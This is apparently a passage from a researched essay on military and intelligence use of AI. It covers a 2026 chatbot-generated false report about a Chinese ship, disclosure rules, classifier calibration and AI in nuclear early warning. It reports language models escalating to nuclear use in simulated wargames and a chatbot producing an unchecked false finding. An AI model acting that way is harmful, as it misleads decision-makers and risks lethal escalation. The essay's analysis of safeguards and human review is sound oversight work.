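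Hegseth had announced an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" in January 2026, promising to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The strategy aimed to give about three million military and civilian personnel access to leading American AI models at every classification level. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that he directed the department in a memo to become "AI-first".

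Supporters of the strategy say that AI can help commanders choose targets and move forces faster, and that the United States must not let China get ahead in military AI. The same worry shapes the wider debate about AI development. When more than 1,300 AI workers called for the country to slow down, people in the administration and others responded by asking about China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They feared losing a lead they put at roughly six months.

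Faster data analysis might also protect civilians. In late February, a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a Decoder article citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found an intelligence analyst's note had gone unnoticed and military data systems were not connected to one another. Software that searched every database quickly might have brought the note to someone's attention. The senators cite Minab as a failure of AI targeting based on outdated data, but it can equally support the case for better software, since people had the right information and did not use it.

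Speed helps most when it gives people a lead they would otherwise have missed, and much less when they are deciding whether the lead is true, especially if the target is a ship. A cargo ship making 15 knots covers 30 nautical miles in two hours, so a two-hour check of the manifest would rarely let it escape unless it was about to reach port and unload. The Patriot crew in 2003 had about one minute to decide. The officials in 2026 almost certainly had far longer, because it takes time to plan a boarding and launch aircraft.

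The Pentagon had been encouraging personnel to use AI for research and formatting, the two jobs this analyst gave it. Hegseth said the Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, would let them "conduct deep research, format documents" and analyse imagery at unprecedented speed, as quoted in The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Nobody has established that the analyst used GenAI.mil. Using AI for both jobs allowed an unchecked answer to circulate as an official report.

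GenAI.mil is used so heavily that occasional serious errors are likely. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in a million led to a false finding serious enough to justify military action, 10 million prompts would produce ten.

The available models were also changing. According to *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026), the US military had used Anthropic's Claude, but the Pentagon cancelled the contract and turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused to remove guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Engadget writes that the Pentagon also reportedly agreed in February to use Grok, from Elon Musk's company, and formed partnerships in May with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. Hurricane forecasters needed months of storms to learn how far to trust one model. Intelligence analysts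 whose tools change every few months may never get comparable experience with one, and they rarely find out quickly whether a prediction was right.

### The case for checking

Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with different instructions and safety standards. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, no single set of rules defines how to verify AI-generated information before an operation relies on it. Decentralisation lets units try tools that suit their work, and a fault in one tool will not affect everyone. But the official who receives a report cannot know which checks its author had to make.

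The senators blamed the administration's priorities, criticising it for revoking National Security Memorandum 25 and for a Pentagon strategy that, in their view, treats governance requirements as obstacles. They also argued that strong professional standards should ensure that no intelligence report contains AI-generated errors, particularly if it could prompt action against a nuclear-armed adversary. No agency could meet that standard if it is taken literally, since intelligence contained serious errors long before chatbots existed. A more practical rule would require someone other than the author to open the original manifest and intercepts before anyone uses a report to justify force.

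That person would need to see the evidence itself. Rereading the report would reveal little, because the chatbot had made it coherent. Asking the same chatbot to confirm its answer would not be an independent check. Missile-warning officers had likewise needed the sensor data in 1980, not just another display. A label disclosing the use of AI would at least have given officials a reason to ask for the evidence, although it would not have shown whether the claim was true.

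Careful review takes time, but veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI was pushing analysts to produce and distribute reports faster. A reviewer who receives eight reports in an eight-hour day can spend an hour on each. If AI lets the same analysts write 32, the reviewer must spend only 15 minutes on each or leave 24 unread. An agency that speeds up writing without adding reviewers has in effect decided to check less, though it could reserve full reviews for the few reports that might lead to the use of force.

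Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts, who are used to these tools, were more likely to trust them without enough scrutiny. This may be true, but it is only an impression, and nobody has said how old the analyst was. The West Point cadets were also young, yet they were harder to mislead than their civilian peers, so youth alone probably does not explain why people trust these tools too much.

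The error also occurred outside the systems that governments guard most carefully. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that AI may create false confidence in the information leaders use to understand a situation. It recommends that nuclear-armed states examine conventional sensors and intelligence systems as well as nuclear command itself. The ship report supports that advice, because a cargo query would not ordinarily count as part of nuclear command, yet the false answer could have brought two nuclear powers into confrontation.

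### A near-disaster or a review that worked

The most reassuring interpretation is that officials did what they should. They began preparations after an alarming report, examined it more carefully as the operation neared, and called the operation off before anyone boarded the ship. Launching aircraft was a reversible precaution, like starting the bombers' engines in June 1980. If the report had been true, officials who waited for certainty before launching aircraft might have lost the ship.

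That reading depends on why officials looked again, which remains unknown. If rules required them to re-examine the evidence before any boarding, a safeguard worked as intended, but if one officer happened to wonder about the manifest, the operation was stopped by luck. A single success doesn't show that review is reliable, because even a review that catches only half of such errors had a 50% chance of catching this one.

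Biddle (2026) argues the opposite in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. He writes that the episode could have led to human extinction, and points out that it happened under direct human supervision. His point about supervision is a good one, because people can supervise a process without examining the evidence behind it. An analyst, the report's readers and the operation's planners all had some opportunity to question the claim, and for a time none of them stopped it.

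The claim about extinction goes well beyond the evidence. For the boarding to cause a war, China would have had to respond with force, and both governments would then have had to let the fighting grow. In 1993, the United States falsely accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none, and the dispute remained diplomatic. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, particularly if the crew had resisted or anyone had died. But "almost started a war" is one person's estimate of how China would have reacted.

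The episode was therefore a serious near miss, though it may not have come close to starting a war. The earlier stages failed, and officials caught the mistake only at the last check, when armed personnel were about to act on it. The Moderate Voice's commentary *A False AI Report Nearly Started a War With China* also acknowledges that officials caught the error, but raises concerns about what would have happened had they found it after the boarding. An earlier check would also have been safer because Chinese forces might have noticed the aircraft and seen them as a threat, whatever the Americans decided next.

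We can also learn little from the near miss about errors in less dramatic reports. One source told CNN that AI tools had produced other hallucinations in the intelligence community. Officials looked closely at this report because they were about to use force. A false report that only adds to someone's background knowledge may never get that attention, and it can stay in the files. The chatbot in this case drew on government holdings, so a later query about the Chinese ship could return the false report as evidence unless someone has withdrawn or corrected it.

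## How intelligence agencies tell decision-makers that AI was used

Officials who read the false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 could not tell that a chatbot had done the analysis. Two British intelligence bodies had already commissioned the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to study how analysts should tell senior readers about work done with AI. They were the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) studied "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning findings that come wholly or partly from machine learning, including large language models.

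### What senior officials wanted to know

Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise on election security, in which 16 senior officials from across government had to respond to assessments that drew on a fictional classifier (software that sorts items into categories).

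The officials questioned assessments that used AI much more closely than they would other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with results that nobody could interpret, and they wanted confirmation from sources that did not use AI. A minority also asked how the system had performed, how experts had evaluated it and how its developers had trained it. One official would not make a policy decision without first discussing the model with an expert.

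The officials generally trusted AI more to identify an event than to work out its cause. This is sensible because developers can test identification against examples with known answers, but they rarely have such examples for causes. The officials thought AI could show them what to investigate, but they would not take high-stakes action on its findings alone.

Participants with technical knowledge led the discussion and left others out of parts of it. One person knew "so little about AI" that they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

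The classifier was invented and had no real error rate, so the exercise could not show whether the officials' caution was algorithm aversion or well-calibrated trust. The officials also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar. That would be reasonable if the systems had a good record by then, but familiarity alone doesn't show that they are reliable.

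### The risks of using AI and of avoiding it

The study warns that AI adds uncertainty to intelligence assessments, which are already uncertain. A model calculates probabilities, and its outputs become less accurate when the data are incomplete or skewed. Analysts often cannot see how the model reached them. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which models degraded over time in 91% of cases, as new data grew less like the training data. Errors can also build up when one model processes another's output. An early AI report of an imminent attack might keep influencing officials even after human analysts had judged the risk to be lower.

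The researchers also warn that analysts who do not use AI could miss key patterns, because they have far more data than they can read. One participant spoke of a risk of "intelligence failure". British standards require comprehensive coverage of the available information, and Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use helpful tools would breach those standards.

In the body of the study, this argument holds only if AI is shown to provide insights that other methods cannot. The executive summary omits this condition, so a minister who read only the summary would take away a stronger claim than the researchers made. The researchers also did not measure how many real patterns analysts miss without AI, or how many false ones AI would add. The warning is plausible, but it is a better reason to test these tools than to trust them.

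Agencies would reduce both risks if they used AI to find leads and then confirmed those leads with other evidence. However, checking the results by hand can use up the time that AI saved.

The study makes six recommendations:

- The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets British analytic standards, should issue standard wording for AI's limitations and decide when analysts must disclose its use.
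- Reports should be understandable without technical knowledge, with further details available on request.
- The academy for intelligence analysts should find out what training they need and provide it.
- Decision-makers and their staff should receive basic briefings on AI and how agencies test it.
- Experts should offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes decisions that depend on AI.
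- A formal programme should accredit AI systems, while each organisation checks that a system suits its own task.

### Probability and confidence

The government set up PHIA after the Butler Review of 2004, which found that key British assessments before the Iraq war had not properly reflected the limits of the evidence. PHIA's Probability Yardstick ties certain words to ranges of probability, so that readers understand "likely" as the analyst meant it. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current ranges. The American equivalent appears in *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

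| British term | Probability | American term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
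| Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

The scales differ most just below 50%. An event with a 42% chance is a "realistic possibility" in a British report and "unlikely" in an American one, so allies who exchange reports in a crisis would benefit from including the percentage.

British analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex or changeable the situation is. The rating shows how well supported the probability is and how easily it could change.

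For example, a well-tested coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and more information would hardly change that estimate. Someone who knows nothing about two chess players might also give each a 50% chance of winning, but would immediately change that estimate after learning that one was a grandmaster. The first estimate deserves high confidence and the second low confidence, even though the probabilities are the same.

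People often confuse confidence levels with probabilities. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, the same factors matter for both, and US agencies define confidence levels differently. ODNI's standards forbid analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. The rule makes sense because a hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack".

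### What a classifier's score of 0.92 means

Suppose software labels a large vehicle in a satellite image "missile launcher" with a score of 0.92. An analyst might be tempted to report a 92% chance that the vehicle is a launcher, or "highly likely" in British intelligence terms.

The score comes from a formula that converts the model's output into a number between 0 and 1. Training tends to push the number up for launchers and down for other vehicles, but it does not guarantee that 92 out of every 100 vehicles with this score are launchers. Engineers can find the actual proportion only by checking the scores against validation data, which are examples they did not use in training and whose correct labels they know from another source.

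The validation images should come from the same satellite, show similar terrain and weather, and include decoys if the adversary is likely to use them. Suppose the engineers have images of 1,000 launchers and 1,000 ordinary trucks, and 150 launchers and 50 trucks score between 0.90 and 0.94. In this test, a vehicle that scores about 0.92 has a 75% chance of being a launcher.

Even that figure holds only where half of the vehicles are launchers. Scores in this range are three times as common among launchers (15%) as among trucks (5%), so a score of 0.92 triples the odds:

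odds after the score = odds before the score × (15% / 5%)

The result depends on the base rate, here the share of such vehicles at the site that are launchers.

| Launchers among such vehicles | Chance that this one is a launcher | British term | American term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3% | Remote chance | Almost no chance |
| 1 in 5 | 43% | Realistic possibility | Unlikely |
| 1 in 2 | 75% | Likely or probable | Likely |
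| 9 in 10 | 96% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

The analyst has to estimate the base rate from other intelligence. The validation set must also include enough images with similar scores. If only eight of its images scored near 0.92, and six of them showed launchers, the true share of such images showing launchers in the test conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 93%.

A report may also claim more than the classifier tested. Evidence that a vehicle is a launcher does not show that it carries a missile, or that anyone is preparing to fire one.

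An analyst who believed that about one in five such vehicles at the site was a launcher might write:

> There is a realistic possibility that the vehicle is a missile launcher. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one image and a rough estimate of how many launchers are at the site. Software flagged the vehicle, and an imagery analyst who examined the image could not rule out an ordinary truck. A radar image due in six hours may settle the question.

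An annex could give the score, the software version and the validation results for readers who want to check the reasoning.

Hughes and colleagues propose a simpler procedure. Analysts would reduce the technical measurements to the model's accuracy and past consistency, then combine these into a single "statistical confidence" rating. They would use that rating to help choose the probability term and the confidence statement.

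The simplification could mislead them, because overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a particular alarm is correct. If one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, a program that labels every vehicle a truck is 99% accurate but never finds a launcher. To judge an alarm, analysts would still need the error rates for the relevant score and an estimate of the base rate.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

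Hughes and colleagues suggest that developers could also make AI more transparent by explaining its outputs. Two common techniques, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the result. In the vehicle example, they might highlight the pixels that raised the score most.

Highlighting the pixels that most influenced a model's score can reveal that the model relied on an irrelevant feature. If the highlighted pixels show snow around the vehicle, the analyst should suspect that the model has learned to associate launchers with snow. But if they show a long cylinder on the vehicle's back, the explanation will look convincing whether the cylinder is a missile or a drainpipe. The label may be wrong even when the model relied on a sensible feature.

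The experiments that Romeo and Conti reviewed give little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard, because users often accepted more of the AI's advice without making more accurate decisions. In a hypothetical experiment, an AI system gives yes-or-no advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. Without explanations, users accept 60 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they decide correctly 70 times. With explanations, they accept 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones. They follow the system 80 times instead of 70 but still decide correctly 70 times, because they accept five more right answers and five more wrong ones.

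An explanation is a useful safeguard only if it makes people reject wrong advice more often without a similar increase in how often they reject right advice. Researchers therefore have to measure the two effects separately. An agency that asks its analysts only whether explanations increased their trust could mistake a rise in automation bias for an improvement.

### American rules on disclosure

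American standards from 2015, which predate any rule specifically about AI, require reports to identify the sources and methods behind their judgements and to keep evidence separate from assumptions. An analyst who let a chatbot interpret a document without mentioning it would have trouble meeting those standards.

ODNI added rules for citing AI in December 2024, when it revised its standard for public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that the new rules apply to classifiers and generative AI. Pangea Research, a website for intelligence practitioners, explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source. Analysts must give enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed and how much to trust it, because a different model version or prompt can change the answer. But the standard governs the use of open sources, so it would not by itself cover a chatbot's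 interpretation of secret intercepts.

A broader directive to the intelligence agencies followed on 17 January 2025. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires them to tell recipients when data was "produced or substantially influenced by" the agencies' AI, for example with a watermark. Staff must be able to challenge and reject AI findings, and they remain responsible for any analysis that uses them. The directive also orders a central register of AI models, which could help a reader find out which system produced a result.

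The duty to inform recipients has several gaps. Agencies can withhold the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods, so readers may get no warning about the most secret systems. The rule also excludes most use of free public tools that an agency has not modified, although the agency may know less about their reliability than about its own systems. The directive does not define how much influence is "substantial". It may not have covered the special operations analyst who wrote the report on the Chinese ship, because it applies only to the intelligence agencies and other units formally designated as part of the intelligence community.

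The administration changed three days after the directive was signed, but the directive stayed in place, and ODNI still listed it in July 2026. The senators who wrote about the ship accused the administration of revoking National Security Memorandum 25. The directive's risk-management rules rely partly on that memorandum, but its disclosure rule does not.

More recent measures focus on adopting and managing AI. A December 2025 law requires agencies to track how well their AI systems perform, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025). In March 2026, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported that ODNI was writing policies and standards to speed adoption. Congress's intelligence committees have since approved bills for fiscal year 2027. The House bill would create a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community,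 according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The Senate bill includes measures on transparency in the agencies' use of AI, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*.

Britain has left more to guidance. Participants in the Turing study generally agreed that a final report would usually need to state only that analysts had used AI, and the study suggested that minor uses might not need to be mentioned at all. The government's public guidance on uncertainty, issued almost a year later in March 2025, does not mention AI.

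A label that says only that AI was used will become less informative as AI spreads. In April 2026, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* reported that the CIA planned to build "AI co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years. They are meant to help draft assessments and verify findings, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. If every report carries the same AI label, the label cannot help readers decide which reports to question. A more useful label would state what the AI did and whether a person checked its work against the original evidence.

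### What a busy minister can use

Some intelligence professionals object that technical caveats are of no use to ministers. One participant in the Turing study said a report that demands any skill or interpretation from its reader "has gone wrong". Martin's *AI and expertise* describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate because they cannot gather and interpret the information themselves. On this view, a minister who has to evaluate a classifier is doing part of the work they delegated.

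Experience during the COVID-19 pandemic supports the objection. Britain's official inquiry heard that Prime Minister Boris Johnson had struggled to understand key terms, statistics and charts. Hughes and colleagues take this as a reason to give decision-makers some technical training. It could equally suggest that training has limits, since Johnson struggled even with scientific advisers to help him throughout the crisis. One participant also warned that describing a tool at length might lead readers to give its results too much weight.

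But leaving out all the caveats would also mislead the minister. Research described by Cambridge Judge Business School found that experts who fully embraced predictive technology and presented its results directly made the future look so certain that laypeople thought they no longer needed the experts' guidance. Those who used the results more selectively preserved some of the uncertainty and kept their role as advisers.

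The best test of a caveat is whether it could change the decision. A minister deciding whether to move aircraft away from the suspected launcher needs to know that the chance is somewhat below even, that it depends on a rough estimate, and that a better image will arrive in six hours. The score and the software version are unnecessary. The facts the minister needs fit in a few plain sentences and bear directly on whether to wait. They would also help if the minister later had to defend the decision in parliament.

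The study's plan to provide further details on request suits readers who know what to ask. But only a minority of the officials in the exercise asked for technical details, and those who most need an optional briefing may be the least likely to attend. Analysts should put any caveat that could change the decision in the main text and the rest in an annex.

The objection justifies leaving out error rates and model specifications, but not a short statement of what a judgement depends on. When an emergency allows only minutes for a decision, nobody will have time for an annex or an expert briefing, so analysts and officials would have to agree in advance on what the warning will say and what each term means.

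## AI in nuclear warning and the rule that a human decides

Officials have very little time to consider caveats about the data after a missile warning, because the missile may arrive within half an hour. The United States and China have both said that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But software may already have filtered, combined and summarised the data before that person decides. Governments have been much less clear about who must check the software's work.

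### What is publicly known in late 2026

The American system for detecting an attack and sending orders to nuclear forces is called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. By some estimates it includes more than 200 ground, space and airborne systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025). "AI in NC3" could therefore mean software that looks for hackers or software that identifies missiles by their heat, and the risks are very different.

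Missile warning has used automation for decades. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes today's early-warning systems as semi-automated. They detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. Software can do the detection and tracking with fixed rules that engineers wrote, without machine learning.

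There is little public evidence of machine learning in live warning systems. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said it was still bringing AI into cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications.

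Isabelle Williams was more worried in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative published in September 2026. She wrote that AI was already entering the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, and that many of these uses had appeared in the wars in Ukraine and Iran. The two accounts are compatible, because an intelligence assessment written with AI can influence how a president interprets a missile warning even if the warning system contains no AI.

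Agahi describes two projects that would bring machine learning closer to the warning itself. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither announcement shows that warning crews now use such software.

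US Strategic Command, the successor to Strategic Air Command, has disclosed little about where it uses AI. When Vox asked, the command referred the question to the Defense Department, which did not respond.

Claims that AI can predict nuclear war are more speculative. The New Republic reported that retired general Stanley McChrystal was advising a company that promotes its technology as unusually good at predicting the future of nuclear warfare. Nobody can check that claim against past nuclear wars, and the company's marketing is not evidence that the government relies on its product.

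### What the commitments cover

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapons employment". Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, said on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Nukes and AI* that the promise appeared in a paragraph about unintended escalation, and that Britain and France adopted versions of it later that year. Strategic Command has since repeated the American wording.

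The word "informing" could make this promise very broad. A missile warning informs the president's decision, so one could argue that a person must take part in every important step in producing it. On a narrower reading, a person only needs to read the software's conclusion and pass it on.

Chris McGuire, who proposed a statement about AI and nuclear decisions while working at the White House in 2021, wants to reserve only the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans. On the same podcast, he called the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" and said AI would greatly benefit early warning. His account is evidence of what some officials intended, but the published wording is broader than he described.

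In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a presentation for Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, Herbert Lin (2025) asked what "in the loop" would mean if the president were "being informed only by screens driven by GPT". He thought the phrase clearly covered the launch decision, but questioned whether it covered the assessment of early-warning data.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi said he would not call this an agreement, only a sentence that appeared in both governments' accounts of a meeting. The sentence does not mention the information used to make that decision.

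Congress then addressed the subject in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, it is US policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or alter the validation of command communications, and that the president's decisions must still require "positive human actions". The section is titled a "sense of Congress", which normally expresses an opinion without creating a binding duty. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section allows AI in early warning.

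In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act with a stricter rule, which would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would also bar AI from authorising a nuclear launch, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*.

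| Commitment | What it reserves for people | Software that filters, combines or summarises warning data |
|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision | Perhaps covered, depending on what counts as "critical" and "in the loop" |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Not mentioned |
| US defence act for 2025 | "Positive human actions" for the president's decision | Allowed, if it does not undermine nuclear safeguards |
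| Senate committee's draft, 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | Not banned |

In a hypothetical warning, software receives 40 signals, discards 37 as harmless, combines the other three into one track and displays "probable launch, confirmed by two sensors". An officer reads this to the president, who decides what to do. Neither of them can tell whether the discarded signals included evidence against an attack. Only the broad reading of the 2022 promise would clearly require a person to check the software's selection.

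American doctrine requires warning to be "unambiguous, reliable, accurate, timely, survivable, and enduring", according to the Arms Control Association. Software can make a warning look unambiguous by leaving out conflicting evidence, but this makes the warning less reliable.

### How one system can remove a second opinion

As in the Cold War false alarms, a second sensor is a useful check only if it detects the missile independently. Data fusion software, which merges satellite and radar data, can remove that independence.

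For example, the satellite might detect a sudden source of heat. The fusion program would then predict where a missile from that spot would appear on radar and search the radar data for a matching signal. Because the heat already suggests a missile, the program's designers may let it accept a weaker signal than the radar would normally report. The program would then combine the two detections into a single track with one confidence score.

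This can help find a real missile sooner. But if the heat came from sunlight on a cloud, the program will search for a missile that doesn't exist and may mistake some of the radar's background noise for one.

In the earlier invented example, an alarm from one sensor in calm times meant a 1% chance of attack, and an alarm from a second, independent sensor raised it to 99%. If the lower threshold lets noise pass as a match 1 time in 100, the "confirmed" warning means only about a 50% chance of attack. If noise passes 1 time in 10, the chance is about 9%. The screen could show the same message in all three cases.

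A learned system might also give too little weight to one of its sources. If the satellite and radar agree in nearly all its training examples, it can score well while using the radar very little. Its answer would then depend mostly on the satellite, even though its operators believed it combined both.

A single score also hides disagreement between sensors. A score of 0.6 could mean that both sensors detected something faint, or that the satellite detected a strong signal and the radar detected nothing. In the first case, officers might wait for clearer data. In the second, they should immediately ask whether the radar could have detected a missile by then and whether the satellite is faulty.

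Fusion can still be an improvement if engineers have measured its errors well. A good program could account for a radar that reports nothing more accurately than a tired officer could. As Agahi suggests, AI could also look for unusual sensor readings that may indicate a malfunction. This would be most useful in a separate program, because a fault in the fusion software could otherwise disable both the warning and the check on it.

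### No real attacks to learn from

No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so there are no recordings of such an attack. Engineers do have recordings of test flights, space launches and conventional missiles. They can use these to train software to recognise a rocket's exhaust, and to measure how often it succeeds.

Agahi points out that software may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. A missile flying towards the sea may be a test, but if it is launched during a war, it may be the start of an attack.

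To train and test software on attacks, engineers have to simulate them. They choose how many missiles the adversary launches, from where, at what intervals and with what decoys or jamming, then calculate what each sensor would record. If the software detected all 300 randomly generated attacks in a test, engineers could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of attacks from the same simulator. They would know much less about how it would handle an attack the simulator's designers had not imagined, and an adversary has good reason to plan one. By contrast, hurricane forecasters could compare their new model's forecasts with real storms every few days.

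False alarms are easier to study than missed attacks because engineers can run the software on real peacetime data. This could distort the software's development. A company can show that its filter removed 90% of false tracks, and making the filter stricter would improve that figure. But a stricter filter might also remove more tracks from a real attack, which nobody can measure.

Crisis data may differ from peacetime data, which Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies as a key challenge in making AI safe for nuclear decisions.

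### Speed and advice about the adversary

Supporters of AI in warning expect it to sort data faster and make fewer mistakes than people. Agahi, who also describes the dangers of AI, writes that analysts may struggle to process the growing volume of satellite and radar data quickly enough in a crisis. Some of the Vincennes crew misremembered an altitude, which software would not do. Software could also compare a suspected launch with every known missile signature, which no officer could do in a few minutes.

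If software could do a five-minute analyst's task in one minute, the president could have four more minutes to decide. The benefit depends on whether leaders use that time to check the warning, and the government might instead plan to respond four minutes earlier. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping AI subordinate to human authority.

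In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the conservative Heritage Foundation rejects letting computers decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He wants military planners to use AI to estimate how an adversary would react to their plans, and to treat the results as one input among others.

In his example, the United States considers destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. A model that includes profiles of China's leaders estimates a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Peters argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people, "it's irresponsible not to use them".

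His argument depends on that "if", which nobody can test. He describes nuclear strategy as anticipating responses in "largely unprecedented contingencies". If the true chance of a strike on Hawaii were 10%, there would still be about a 12% chance of getting through 20 such crises without one, so 20 crises without a strike would not rule that figure out. No such crisis has happened. Planners already have to guess how China would respond, and a model might help them notice a reaction they had overlooked. But an official might mistake a figure of 2% for a measurement and take a risk because of it.

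Peters also writes that AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts in one study. In that study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played rival national leaders in 21 games. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for limited use, were used in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, a rule that simulated accidents replaced the model's choice with a more extreme one.

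The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that the accidents could only make a conflict worse. The models also played leaders rather than advisers, in fictional crises designed to pressure them. A president therefore cannot use the 95% figure to judge how often a model would recommend using nuclear weapons.

A less famous result is more relevant to advice. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Testers who saw only the open-ended games would still have badly misjudged how the model behaved in the deadline games.

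### The case against

Writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI could contribute to such a war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. AI could do all of this without controlling a weapon, so a ban on automated launch would not prevent it.

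AI could both add to information overload, as they warn, and help busy analysts by sorting data, as some hope. A filter that removes duplicate signals reduces the amount people must read, but a chatbot that produces new assessments, forecasts and options increases it. A government could introduce both tools at once.

Agahi adds that officials could rely on an AI assessment that omits important information or uncertainties, and she cites the strike on the Iranian school in Minab in support. A missile-warning crew would have less time and fewer sources than analysts who choose conventional targets, so the danger of relying on an unchecked assessment is at least as great for the crew.

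Officials and engineers may also miss the problem. Williams writes that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. She also warns that AI could shorten the time for decisions so much that people would have to rely on it to keep up. A human would still give the order, but would have no time to question the evidence.

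These objections apply much more strongly to some uses than to others. Engineers can use real recordings to test a program that finds faulty sensors or recognises rocket exhaust, and crews can keep their existing equipment as a check. Nobody has comparable evidence for software that labels a launch an attack or predicts an adversary's response, and those outputs could have the greatest influence on a president.

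### Which safeguards would help

Separate data paths would address the loss of independence. Satellite and radar data would each reach warning crews through their own software and display, beside the fused picture. Crews would have to compare all three before reporting a confirmed attack. After June 1980, SAC similarly told its officers to compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data. Different teams should write the software for the two sensors, using different simulated attacks, or both programs might make the same mistake.

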